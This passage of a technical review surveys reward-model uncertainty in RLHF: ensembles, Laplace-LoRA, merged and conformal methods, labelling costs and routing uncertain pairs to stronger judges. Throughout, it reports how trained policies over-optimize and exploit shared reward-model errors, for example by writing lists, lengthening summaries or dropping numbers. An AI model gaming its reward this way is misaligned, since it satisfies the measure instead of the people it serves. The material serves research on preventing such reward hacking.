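| B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.8 from all five | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The mean ranks A above B because one member gives A a very high reward, while the two cautious rules rank B above A. The cautious rules disagree about A and C. Every member scores A above C, but the variance penalty ranks A last because it penalizes an unusually high reward as much as an unusually low one. The penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a value of λ that suits one ensemble may be far too cautious for another.

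Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the plausible rewards and a smaller β means more caution. As β grows the result approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero it approaches the minimum. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is exact if the plausible rewards are normally distributed. With β = 1, that matches the last column of the table. The full formula gives response A a reward of 1.22 instead of 0, which puts it back above C. The variance penalty therefore implicitly assumes that members' rewards spread evenly around their mean.

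### Label noise, best-of-n and PPO

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Because disagreement rates of about 25% are common among human raters, they also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same labels. The members differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

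The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. With noisy labels the improvement reached about 75%, but the mean rule over-optimized. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization with either set of labels.

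The percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if the gold model added 1 to every score, the same rise would be a 21% gain. Whether the gold score eventually starts to fall is more informative, because it does not depend on the zero point.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that it lowered the final gold score.

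Coste and colleagues also measured how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the variance penalty. As the argument for ensembles predicts, the policy therefore moves towards responses on which members disagree unless discouraged. Ensembles of four or five members usually performed about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The gains persisted with the largest proxy reward models, which were nearly the size of the policy.

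A bias that many raters share, such as a preference for long answers, would lead every ensemble member to learn the same mistake. Reversing a quarter of the labels does not reproduce such a bias. The test could not detect the mistake anyway, because the model that supplies the labels also judges the result, as in the Google DeepMind studies.

### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and their sample of the pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for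 each task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble contains five reward models built on the same pretrained model, and a pretraining ensemble contains five reward models each built on a different one.

Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged when one of them selected the responses. With three-billion-parameter models, a reward model choosing among 64 summaries scored its choice 2.21 points above its average for an unselected summary. Scores from reward models that shared its pretraining rose 89% as much, and scores from those with different pretraining rose 76% as much. This supports Gleave and Irving's 2022 suspicion that ensemble members built on one pretrained model are too similar.

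The pretraining ensembles also selected better responses. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. The reward models being tested have three billion parameters, and the ensembles use the mean rule.

| Task | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
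| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, also favoured both kinds of ensemble over single reward models. In its judgements of helpfulness, however, the two kinds did not differ significantly.

Even pretraining ensembles over-optimized during reinforcement learning when the reward models were small. On Reddit summaries with the smallest T5 models, reducing the KL weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from −0.34 to −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble and the mean rule. The score fell further with a single reward model, from −0.46 to −1.78.

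Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the mean of the ensemble's scores was usually the best rule or close to it, and that using the minimum was worse overall. This differs from Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels. The difference may be because choosing the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 3.2, which makes it less likely that the selected response is one that a single member greatly overrated. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were also mostly larger. Neither study varies these factors together, so the best rule may depend on how strongly the developer optimizes.

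### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several ways that policies exploited the whole ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training with a pretraining ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Policies trained on individual members showed the same patterns, so a cautious rule had no disagreement between members to penalize.

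A simple model shows why agreement among ensemble members is not evidence of correctness. Each member's error is b + eᵢ, where b is common to all members and eᵢ is specific to that member. Averaging reduces the contribution of eᵢ but leaves b unchanged, and disagreement reveals only eᵢ. If b and eᵢ each have a variance of 1, a single member's error has a variance of 2. Averaging five members reduces it to 1.2, and no number of members can reduce it below 1. As the policy searches for high rewards, it finds responses with a large positive b, because neither averaging nor disagreement exposes that error.

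Ensemble members can share an error because they were trained on the same labels or similar pretraining text, or because they have the same architecture. If raters slightly preferred longer summaries, every member might learn to score longer summaries higher, even at lengths no rater saw. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from their training data. They suggest that epistemic neural networks, which Google DeepMind researchers later used to choose queries, may fail in the same way.

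Developers who cannot afford to pretrain several models could build an ensemble from existing models by different companies. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the responses that optimization finds. Checking disagreement on ordinary held-out comparisons would therefore not be enough to show that the models make different errors on those responses.

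### A Bayesian reward model from one fit

Yang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead of training several. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, works as follows:

1. Fit the adapters. They train LoRA's small added weights, or adapters, with the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty on large weights. Call the fitted weights θ̂.
2. Approximate the posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the labels. Near θ̂ its logarithm is roughly quadratic, so the method treats it as a Gaussian centred on θ̂ with covariance Σ = (H + δI)⁻¹. H is the curvature of the loss at θ̂, δ is the strength of the weight penalty and I is the identity matrix.
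3. Linearize the model. For weights θ close to θ̂, the reward changes by about g · (θ − θ̂), where g is the gradient of the response's reward with respect to the adapter weights.
4. Calculate the variance of the reward, which is Λ = gᵀ Σ g.
5. Subtract a penalty. The adjusted reward is either r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, where k sets the degree of caution.

For the linearized model, H is the information matrix from the bandit theory, with differences in gradients in place of differences in fixed features. √Λ is therefore a width like the one the confidence-width rule uses, but for one response instead of a pair.

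Suppose there are only two adapter weights and δ = 1. The labels give a curvature of 24 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so the variances of the weights are 1/25 and 1. A response with reward 3 and gradient (2, 0) has a reward variance of 0.16, and one with reward 4 and gradient (0, 2) has a reward variance of 4. With the first penalty and k = 1, their adjusted rewards are 2.6 and 2.0. The second response now ranks below the first because its high reward depends on a weight that the labels provide no information about.

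Yang and colleagues used a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and the same kind of seven-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. The policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually declined as n increased. Both Laplace-LoRA penalties did considerably better, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low KL divergence. An ordinary ensemble also did significantly better than the single proxy, and applying Laplace-LoRA to each member improved it further. Yang and colleagues plot these results without giving percentages. They write in their conclusion that the method also works in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

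The combined method treats the ensemble members' errors as independent. If five members each have a reward variance of 1, its formula gives their average a variance of 0.2, but the variance would be 1 if their errors were identical. The formula also leaves out disagreement between the members' fitted rewards.

### Cheaper ensembles

During PPO, every member of an ordinary ensemble has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation by giving one language model three linear output heads and using the lowest of their scores. In a PPO test with 1.3-billion-parameter proxy reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model, the multi-head model led to a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. It needed only one pass through the training data, while each separate model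 had three.

Three separate models may be a weak standard, because Coste and colleagues found that results improved noticeably when they went from three members to four. The heads also share nearly all of the model, so they are unlikely to make different errors. According to Yang and colleagues, another group found in 2024 that ensembles of separate LoRA adapters were about as good as full ensembles for best-of-n, while ensembles of final layers gave only limited improvements.

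In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train several components and merge them into one model. They copy parts of a fine-tuned language model to make eight "experts". One is always active, and a router selects among the other seven for each token. After training the model on human preferences, they average the experts' weights, giving the always-active expert a 75% share and learning the other shares from 1,000 comparisons. The merged model scores responses as quickly as an ordinary reward model, whereas a four-member ensemble takes about four times as long. Training takes about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary reward model and four for the ensemble.

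Fu and Xue compared policies trained with these reward models, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The table shows how the best merged version did against each ensemble rule.

| Opponent | Merged model wins | Ties | Merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The merged model's lead was smallest over the mean rule, and another merged version lost to the mean but beat both cautious rules. This suggests the mean was the strongest of the three ensemble rules here, as Eisenstein and colleagues had found with human preferences. Merging gave some protection against over-optimization, but the gold score still declined somewhat after its peak. Merging also produces only one reward per response, so a developer loses the uncertainty estimate that could help choose queries or send doubtful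 cases to a stronger judge.

### Reward distributions and in-context models

Some later reward models estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) represents each response's reward as a distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. During policy training, the method stores the distributions for recent responses, estimates each new response's uncertainty by comparing its distribution with the stored ones, and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward. Because the stored responses come from the policy itself, the basis for comparison changes as the policy does, which could make gradual drift harder to detect.

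*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures how far a response's features lie from those typical of the fine-tuned starting model. If h is the response's feature vector and Σ describes how features vary under the starting model, the basic penalty is proportional to √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h). A refined version measures distance from a reference vector. This comes closer to Eisenstein and colleagues' recommendation to represent the shift away from the training data explicitly. The penalty could detect a sudden increase in lists even if every ensemble member rewarded them, but it would also penalize a response that differs from typical ones because it is better.

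*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction instead of ensembles, which it describes as too computationally intensive for online training. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set the width of an interval so that it contains the correct value with a chosen frequency. The standard guarantee assumes that new examples resemble the held-out ones, but policy training moves outputs away from them by design. An interval that is reliable at the start may therefore be too narrow later, when over-optimization is most likely.

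*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model to adapt to examples of preferences in its prompt. For each pair of responses, the model predicts a beta distribution over the chance that the first is better. Two outputs per response set the distribution's mean and how tightly it is concentrated. Training rewards correct predictions but penalizes distributions that move far from uniform, and the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows.

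The researchers prove that this loss has a finite optimum. With a uniform prior and a penalty weight of λ/N, the best predicted preference is

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ = 0.1, this is 92% for one example and 99% for eight. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing the prediction towards 100%. The result concerns confidence on labelled training pairs, although Hong and colleagues describe it as a guarantee against over-optimization of the reward model. A policy could still produce new responses that the model wrongly prefers. The model also follows whatever preferences its examples express. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, its predictions agreed with those preferences up to 89% of the time.

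The reinforcement-learning test used math problems, whose final answers a program can check. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with the new reward model reached 53.8% on a set of 500 problems with λ = 0.1, but only 50.2% with λ = 0.5. Training with an ordinary reward model gave 51.4%, and training with the answer checker gave 50.4%. The experiment multiplied each response's predicted quality by its confidence instead of subtracting a penalty. If two responses both have a predicted quality of −2, a confidence of 0.5 gives a reward of −1 and a confidence of 2 gives −4, so the more uncertain response gets the higher reward.

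The choice of uncertainty method may matter less than the underlying model. *RewardUQ* found that model size and initialization had the most meaningful effect on accuracy and calibration, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. Neither accuracy nor calibration directly measures resistance to over-optimization.

### Model sizes and judges

Since 2023, researchers have shown that cheaper methods can match or beat small ensembles, but mostly in tests that resemble the original ones.

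| Study | Size of the uncertainty-aware or merged reward models | Judge of the finished policy or selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 7 million to 1.3 billion | Gold reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 220 million to 3 billion | Larger reward model and PaLM 2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 70 million | Gold reward model |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Gold reward model |
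| Fu and Xue | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | Gold reward model and GPT-4.1 nano |
| Hong and colleagues | 3 to 4 billion | Answer checker |

None of these six studies reports human evaluations, and their reward models are far smaller than current commercial language models. Larger reward models over-optimize less, so the benefit of a penalty could shrink with scale. But it could also persist, because more capable policies may find errors that weaker ones miss.

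The choice of judge can also hide over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimization when the judge was PaLM 2 than when it was the T5 reward model, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. Fu and Xue's gold model also shares its training data with the proxies, so it may fail to detect some of their errors.

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward model on fresh labels. New labels can correct an error that all ensemble members share, which a penalty on their disagreement cannot detect, if raters recognize the error. Asghari and colleagues' online system does not answer this question because it uses its ensemble only to choose queries.

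## What laboratories disclose about labelling and its cost

Meta collected new comparisons every week while developing Llama 2. Its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives a total of 1,418,091, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues had collected for summaries. At that volume, a modest reduction could save hundreds of thousands of labels. Whether the saving is worth the effort depends on what a label costs, and developers publish much less about the price of labels than about their number.

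### Human comparisons at Meta

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses, chose the better one and rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". The two responses came from different variants of the model and were sampled at different temperatures to make them more varied. For safety data, Meta told annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, so the annotators themselves looked for the model's weaknesses, which is part of what an acquisition rule is meant to do. Meta does not describe using reward uncertainty to choose prompts or pairs.

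*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process repeated over six rounds. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tools 6%, and other languages 5%, but Meta does not disclose the total number of comparisons. Two different models answered each prompt. As Llama 3 improved, Meta made the prompts more complex in areas where the model still lagged. This also directs labels to the model's weaknesses, but people identify them by reviewing its performance instead of using an estimate of uncertainty.

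Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs in which annotators had rated the preferred response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded the rest. In 2022, Anthropic left out comparisons in which crowdworkers had expressed only the weakest preference, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' alignment practices. Near-ties are hard to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs they rated "significantly better", but on only 55% of those in the lowest category.

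Discarding near-ties means paying for unused labels. If a quarter of all comparisons were near-ties, discarding them would raise the cost of each usable comparison by a third. A rule that avoided pairs with similar predicted rewards could reduce this waste, even if the remaining labels were no more informative.

Neither Llama report gives a price per comparison or describes an acquisition rule. Meta may still have used such a rule and kept it private, or considered it too minor to describe.

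### AI judges in open models

The Allen Institute for AI used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label preference data for Tulu 3, an openly documented model. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared several judges on the same 10,000 randomly sampled UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B led to similar results, so the developers chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, speed and lower price per request. *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes the Tulu 3 recipe as treating every prompt alike, however uncertain the quality of the responses. For its later model Olmo 3, the institute used delta learning, which needs no judge.

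The closest thing to active selection in these accounts is the work of Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, at the company Skywork AI. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million for training. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, they repeated three steps:

1. They trained a reward model and tested it on pairs that people had carefully checked.
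2. They searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to the ones the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about.
3. AI judges labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

The number of new pairs depended on p, the probability that the reward model assigned to the response people preferred. If p was 0.5 or less, the program retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieved up to 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four for p = 0.55 and one for p = 0.95. Because p comes from a single model, it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. The main ablations do not compare this search with a random one, so they do not show whether it saved labels.

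| Model | Source of labels | Prompts and pairs | Role of model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons by people | Annotators wrote prompts; two model variants answered | None described |
| Llama 3 | People; total undisclosed | Harder prompts where the model lagged; two different models answered | None described |
| Tulu 3 | GPT-4o | Several models answered; the judge's scores determined the pair | None; the same rule for every prompt |
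| Olmo 3 | No judge needed for delta-learning pairs | A larger and a smaller model from one family answered | None in delta learning |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | People and AI judges, checking existing pairs | 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets | Errors and low confidence guided the search for pairs to relabel |

### Why a laboratory might want to save labels

Labels go out of date as the model changes. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on the outputs of a newer policy, so it collected comparisons with the latest version of Llama 2 before each round of tuning. For Llama 3, it trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used mainly the latest ones for DPO. If each of the six rounds had produced the same number of comparisons, the last round of DPO would have used mainly about a sixth of the total. A developer that needs new labels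 in every round can benefit each time from better selection of what to label.

Reliable labels also cost more than a single quick judgment. Nvidia had three to five people independently judge each comparison in its open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), and kept the three judgments that agreed most. It chose prompts from one source to cover a range of topics and levels of complexity, and used two different models to answer each prompt.

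Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested how much the labelling procedure matters. Their initial reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding data that annotators had checked by reading only the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points. Giving annotators extra information, such as the type of task and what a good answer should contain, raised it by 1.1. The full procedure, in which they could also use search engines and AI assistants, raised it by 3.2. The three groups of data differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the smallest gain could be noise, but the largest probably isn't. The full procedure takes more work per label, so each label avoided saves more work.

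At least one large laboratory has studied the problem. Asghari and colleagues, who reported the tenfold saving with a simulated rater, belong to a Google DeepMind group called the Efficient Agent Team. They took their prompts from a collection that Google routinely uses for post-training. Their paper is not evidence that Google uses the method in its products.

Adaptive labelling has also reduced the number of human labels needed for model evaluation. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) used votes from Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. With a budget of 30% to 50% of the votes, adaptive selection needed 37% to 48% fewer labels than random selection to produce an equally precise estimate. This task is easier than preference training because it requires estimating an average, not predicting preferences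 for any response a model might write.

### Cheaper substitutes

Developers can avoid human labels for much of their training data. Geng and colleagues put the cost of the Tulu 3 labels at about $10,000. Cutting the number of labels to a sixth would save about $8,300, and a few weeks of an engineer's time could easily cost that much.

Simple rules can also reduce the number of judgments without estimating uncertainty. In *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, 65 models answer each prompt, which gives 2,080 possible pairs. TaP groups the responses into five clusters by similarity and keeps one from each, leaving ten pairs. It always keeps the response from GPT-4, so that every set includes a good answer. Choosing from each cluster should preserve much of the variety, though it could miss a pair particularly informative for the reward model.

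Developers may not need comparisons when a program can check the answer. Meta generated about a million coding dialogues for Llama 3 by having the model write programs and tests, run them, and correct the errors. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta describes synthetic data as cheaper and easier to scale than intensive human annotation. It also relied mainly on synthetic examples for very long documents, because they are so tedious to read that human annotation was largely impractical.

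These substitutes leave people a smaller but harder set of questions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues argue that simple rules often cannot capture complex preferences. In their experiments, filtering data with AI judges alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points over its starting level, compared with 2.3 points for human checking. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the AI-only result. A relatively small number of careful human labels may therefore improve many AI labels, which is a reason to select the examples people label well.

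### Whether more labels still help

*Does RLHF Scale?*, by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, did not vary the number of human comparisons. It is still sometimes cited as evidence that additional labels barely improve a model, which would let a laboratory save money by collecting fewer random ones. Asghari and colleagues, for example, describe the study as finding insignificant gains even from much larger quantities of preference data.

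They increased the number of prompts used to train the policy to more than 200,000 and tracked the model's performance during training. Scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly and then levelled off, while the learned reward kept climbing. Sampling more responses to each prompt also helped, with the largest gains between one and four responses. With a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

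The results for reward-model data were much more encouraging. Hou and colleagues used a set of 11,000 mathematics questions and varied the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. More of either improved the reward model's ability to pick a correct answer. For the same amount of data, adding questions worked better than adding solutions, and performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions. They recommend collecting as much varied reward-model data as possible but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for policy training. Since mathematical solutions are either right or wrong, the result may not carry over to matters of taste. On a benchmark of general chat, a larger reward model produced a worse policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in human preferences.

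*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which also concerns policy training, reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. It attributes the drop to a shortage of high-quality prompts.

The accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still improving when Meta stopped adding preference comparisons, after more than a million. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that adding checked preference pairs steadily improved their reward model, but adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 pairs (1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the data), outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

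This supports choosing data carefully, but checking whether an existing label is correct differs from deciding which new label to request. A developer could follow the Skywork approach and still choose new comparisons at random.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Each AI judgment costs little, but reinforcement learning requires a great many of them. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in runs that involved about 117,000 pairs of responses. A reward model can score a pair almost immediately, while a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 may write a long analysis first, so they used the reward model by default and sent DeepSeek-R1 only the pairs the reward model was uncertain about.

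Their reward model reads both responses together and estimates the difference in reward. It measures uncertainty from a set of features φ with

u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ),

where λ is a scaling factor. Σ is the inverse of an information matrix with p(1 − p) weights, plus a small constant for stability, so φᵀ Σ φ is the squared width from the bandit theory. The score is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and increases for unfamiliar ones. If it exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which response is better. Xu and colleagues do not use a predicted preference near 0.5 as the test, because a stronger judge can supply missing knowledge but cannot settle a genuine tie.

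The reward model was trained on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs. The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
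| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |

Counting only calls exaggerates the advantage of selecting pairs by uncertainty, because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. But selection was also more accurate in about the same time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541 seconds. On RM-Bench, a harder test, sending 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9% when they were chosen by uncertainty and to 77.1% when they were chosen at random.

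The benefit for the finished policy is less certain. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons when trained without DeepSeek-R1, 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it judged a similar share chosen at random. But when DeepSeek-R1 judged a random 6% of pairs, the policy won only 26.5%, less than without it, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

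This system resembles active learning but omits the final step, retraining the reward model on the new answers. DeepSeek-R1's answer affects only the current policy update, so each call settles only one pair. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the answers to the training data and sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators. That would let a laboratory use people only where its automatic judges are unreliable.

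Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a simpler form of routing to check tens of millions of existing pairs. They kept a pair if the reward model agreed with the recorded preference, and otherwise asked AI judges. This method detects disagreement with the label rather than uncertainty, so a pair would pass even if the reward model gave the recorded preference a probability of only 51%. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* uses Thompson sampling to choose among several reward models, which avoids running all of them on every response.

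### When selection pays for itself

Choosing comparisons saves money if

labels saved × price per label > added compute + cost of delay.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides most of the figures for an example. Using 10,000 selected pairs instead of 60,000 random ones saves 50,000 labels. The paper estimates that generating 1.8 million responses takes 600 GPU hours and scoring them takes another 600, so each task handles 3,000 responses per GPU hour. The example assumes a GPU hour costs $4.

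An AI label requires two scores and costs about 0.27 cents, so 50,000 labels cost $133. Selection requires generating 180,000 more responses than random pairing does, which takes 60 GPU hours. Running the selection program takes about five more hours, bringing the cost of the added compute to $261. Selection therefore loses money, and a different GPU price would not change this, because the label and compute costs would change by the same factor.

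For an expert label, assume that a specialist earns $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to compare two long answers.

| | AI label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|
| Price per label | $0.0027 | $25 |
| Saving on 50,000 labels | $133 | $1,250,000 |
| Added compute | $261 | $261 |
| Net saving before delay | −$128 | about $1,250,000 |

The break-even price is about half a cent per label. Almost all human labels cost more, so compute alone is not a good reason to reject selection when people do the labelling. With AI labels and ten responses per prompt instead of 30, selection would require slightly less compute than labelling 60,000 random pairs, provided that 10,000 labels were still enough and the ten models were no slower on average.

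Delay can matter more than compute. The experiment used batches of 64, so 10,000 labels would take 157 rounds, or more than seven months if experts completed one batch each working day. Batches of 1,000 would take ten rounds, or ten weeks at one per week, but each pair would be chosen without using the labels from the rest of its batch. A hundred experts working full time could label all 60,000 random pairs in just under four weeks. Selection in batches of 1,000 would take about six weeks longer, which would be worthwhile if each week of delay cost less than about $200,000. A developer that already collects labels in weekly batches, as Meta did, would lose much less time.

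The most doubtful figure in the expert example is the number of labels saved, since it comes from an AI judge. BAL-PM's saving of about a third on Reddit summaries is based on human labels. At that rate, experts would label 40,000 selected pairs instead of 60,000, which would save $500,000 for about $1,500 of added compute. But the selected pairs might take longer to judge. In the RewardBench tests, DeepSeek-R1 took between 16% and 70% longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, after subtracting the reward model's running time. If experts slowed down by a similar amount, the effect of labelling a third fewer pairs could range from cutting the labelling cost by about a fifth to raising it by about an eighth.

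## Which earlier work the new papers cite

By 2019, robotics researchers had published rules for choosing comparisons, ways to avoid repetitive batches, and a proof that one popular rule could favour useless questions. The reference lists of later papers show how much of this work they cite and which other fields they cite as sources.

### Four reference lists

The count below covers four papers, each from a different strand of the language-model research: Mehta and colleagues (bandit theory), Muldrew and colleagues (DPO), Dwaracherla and colleagues (simulated raters), and Coste and colleagues (over-optimization). Robotics work counts if it concerns active preference learning. That includes the 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues, the papers by Bıyık, Akrour, Daniel and Wilson, and PEBBLE, a 2021 method for training simulated robots from human feedback. A work is "discussed" if the citing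 paper at least briefly describes what it did, and "listed" if it is only named alongside others.

The table also covers Gleave and Irving's 2022 study. It is not robotics research, but it had already tested active selection on text.

| Paper | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Active preference learning in robotics | Gleave and Irving, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Discussed | Akrour, listed | Not cited |
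| Coste and colleagues | Discussed briefly | PEBBLE, listed | Discussed |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Not cited | None | Not cited |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Not cited | None | Not cited |

Two of the four papers cite Christiano and colleagues. Two cite robotics work on active preference learning without discussing it. None cites the 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues or anything by Bıyık. Four hand-picked papers are too few to estimate how common these omissions are. Reference lists also change between versions. The paper by Mehta and colleagues dates from 2023, but the version counted here cites work from 2024.

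One entry in the table is uncertain. Mehta and colleagues cite "Akour" for the 2014 work *Robust Preference Learning-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The name is probably a misspelling of Akrour, who helped build the APRIL system in 2012. If this citation is not counted, only one of the four papers cites the robotics work.

The papers that cite Christiano and colleagues credit them for the learned reward, not for their method of choosing queries. Mehta and colleagues say training a reward model made it possible to collect human feedback efficiently. They give the Atari experiments as an example but do not mention that Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose the queries.

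Coste and colleagues credit the 2017 paper with popularizing the modern form of RLHF and cite it as an example of retraining the reward model on fresh labels. They cite PEBBLE separately, as one of four papers that use ensemble disagreement to guide an agent's exploration, and do not mention its use of human preferences.

### A different paper by Sadigh

Dwaracherla and colleagues cite Sadigh's 2018 article *Planning for Cars That Coordinate with People*, but not the paper on preference queries. The article describes a car that learns about a human driver's internal state by acting and observing how the driver responds, without asking the driver to compare two manoeuvres.

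Dwaracherla and colleagues cite the article twice, once among examples of algorithms that maximize information gain and once among the information-seeking schemes that their own algorithms build on. They therefore credit robotics for the general idea of acting to learn something, but not for choosing which comparisons to show a person.

Sadigh and Dragan co-wrote both the 2017 and 2018 papers, so the earlier one would have been easy to find. The citation does not show whether Dwaracherla and colleagues considered the 2017 paper less relevant or had not come across it.

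### Infomax and information gain

Of the rules in Dwaracherla and colleagues' paper, infomax most resembles the robotics work. Its score is the variance of the predicted preference across plausible reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues' information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the expected difficulty of answering, has the same structure even though the formula looks different.

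Let p be the probability that one plausible reward function gives to the first response winning, and let p̄ be the average of p over all of them. Information gain is

H(p̄) − average of H(p),

where H is entropy. Replacing H(p) with p(1 − p), which also peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, gives

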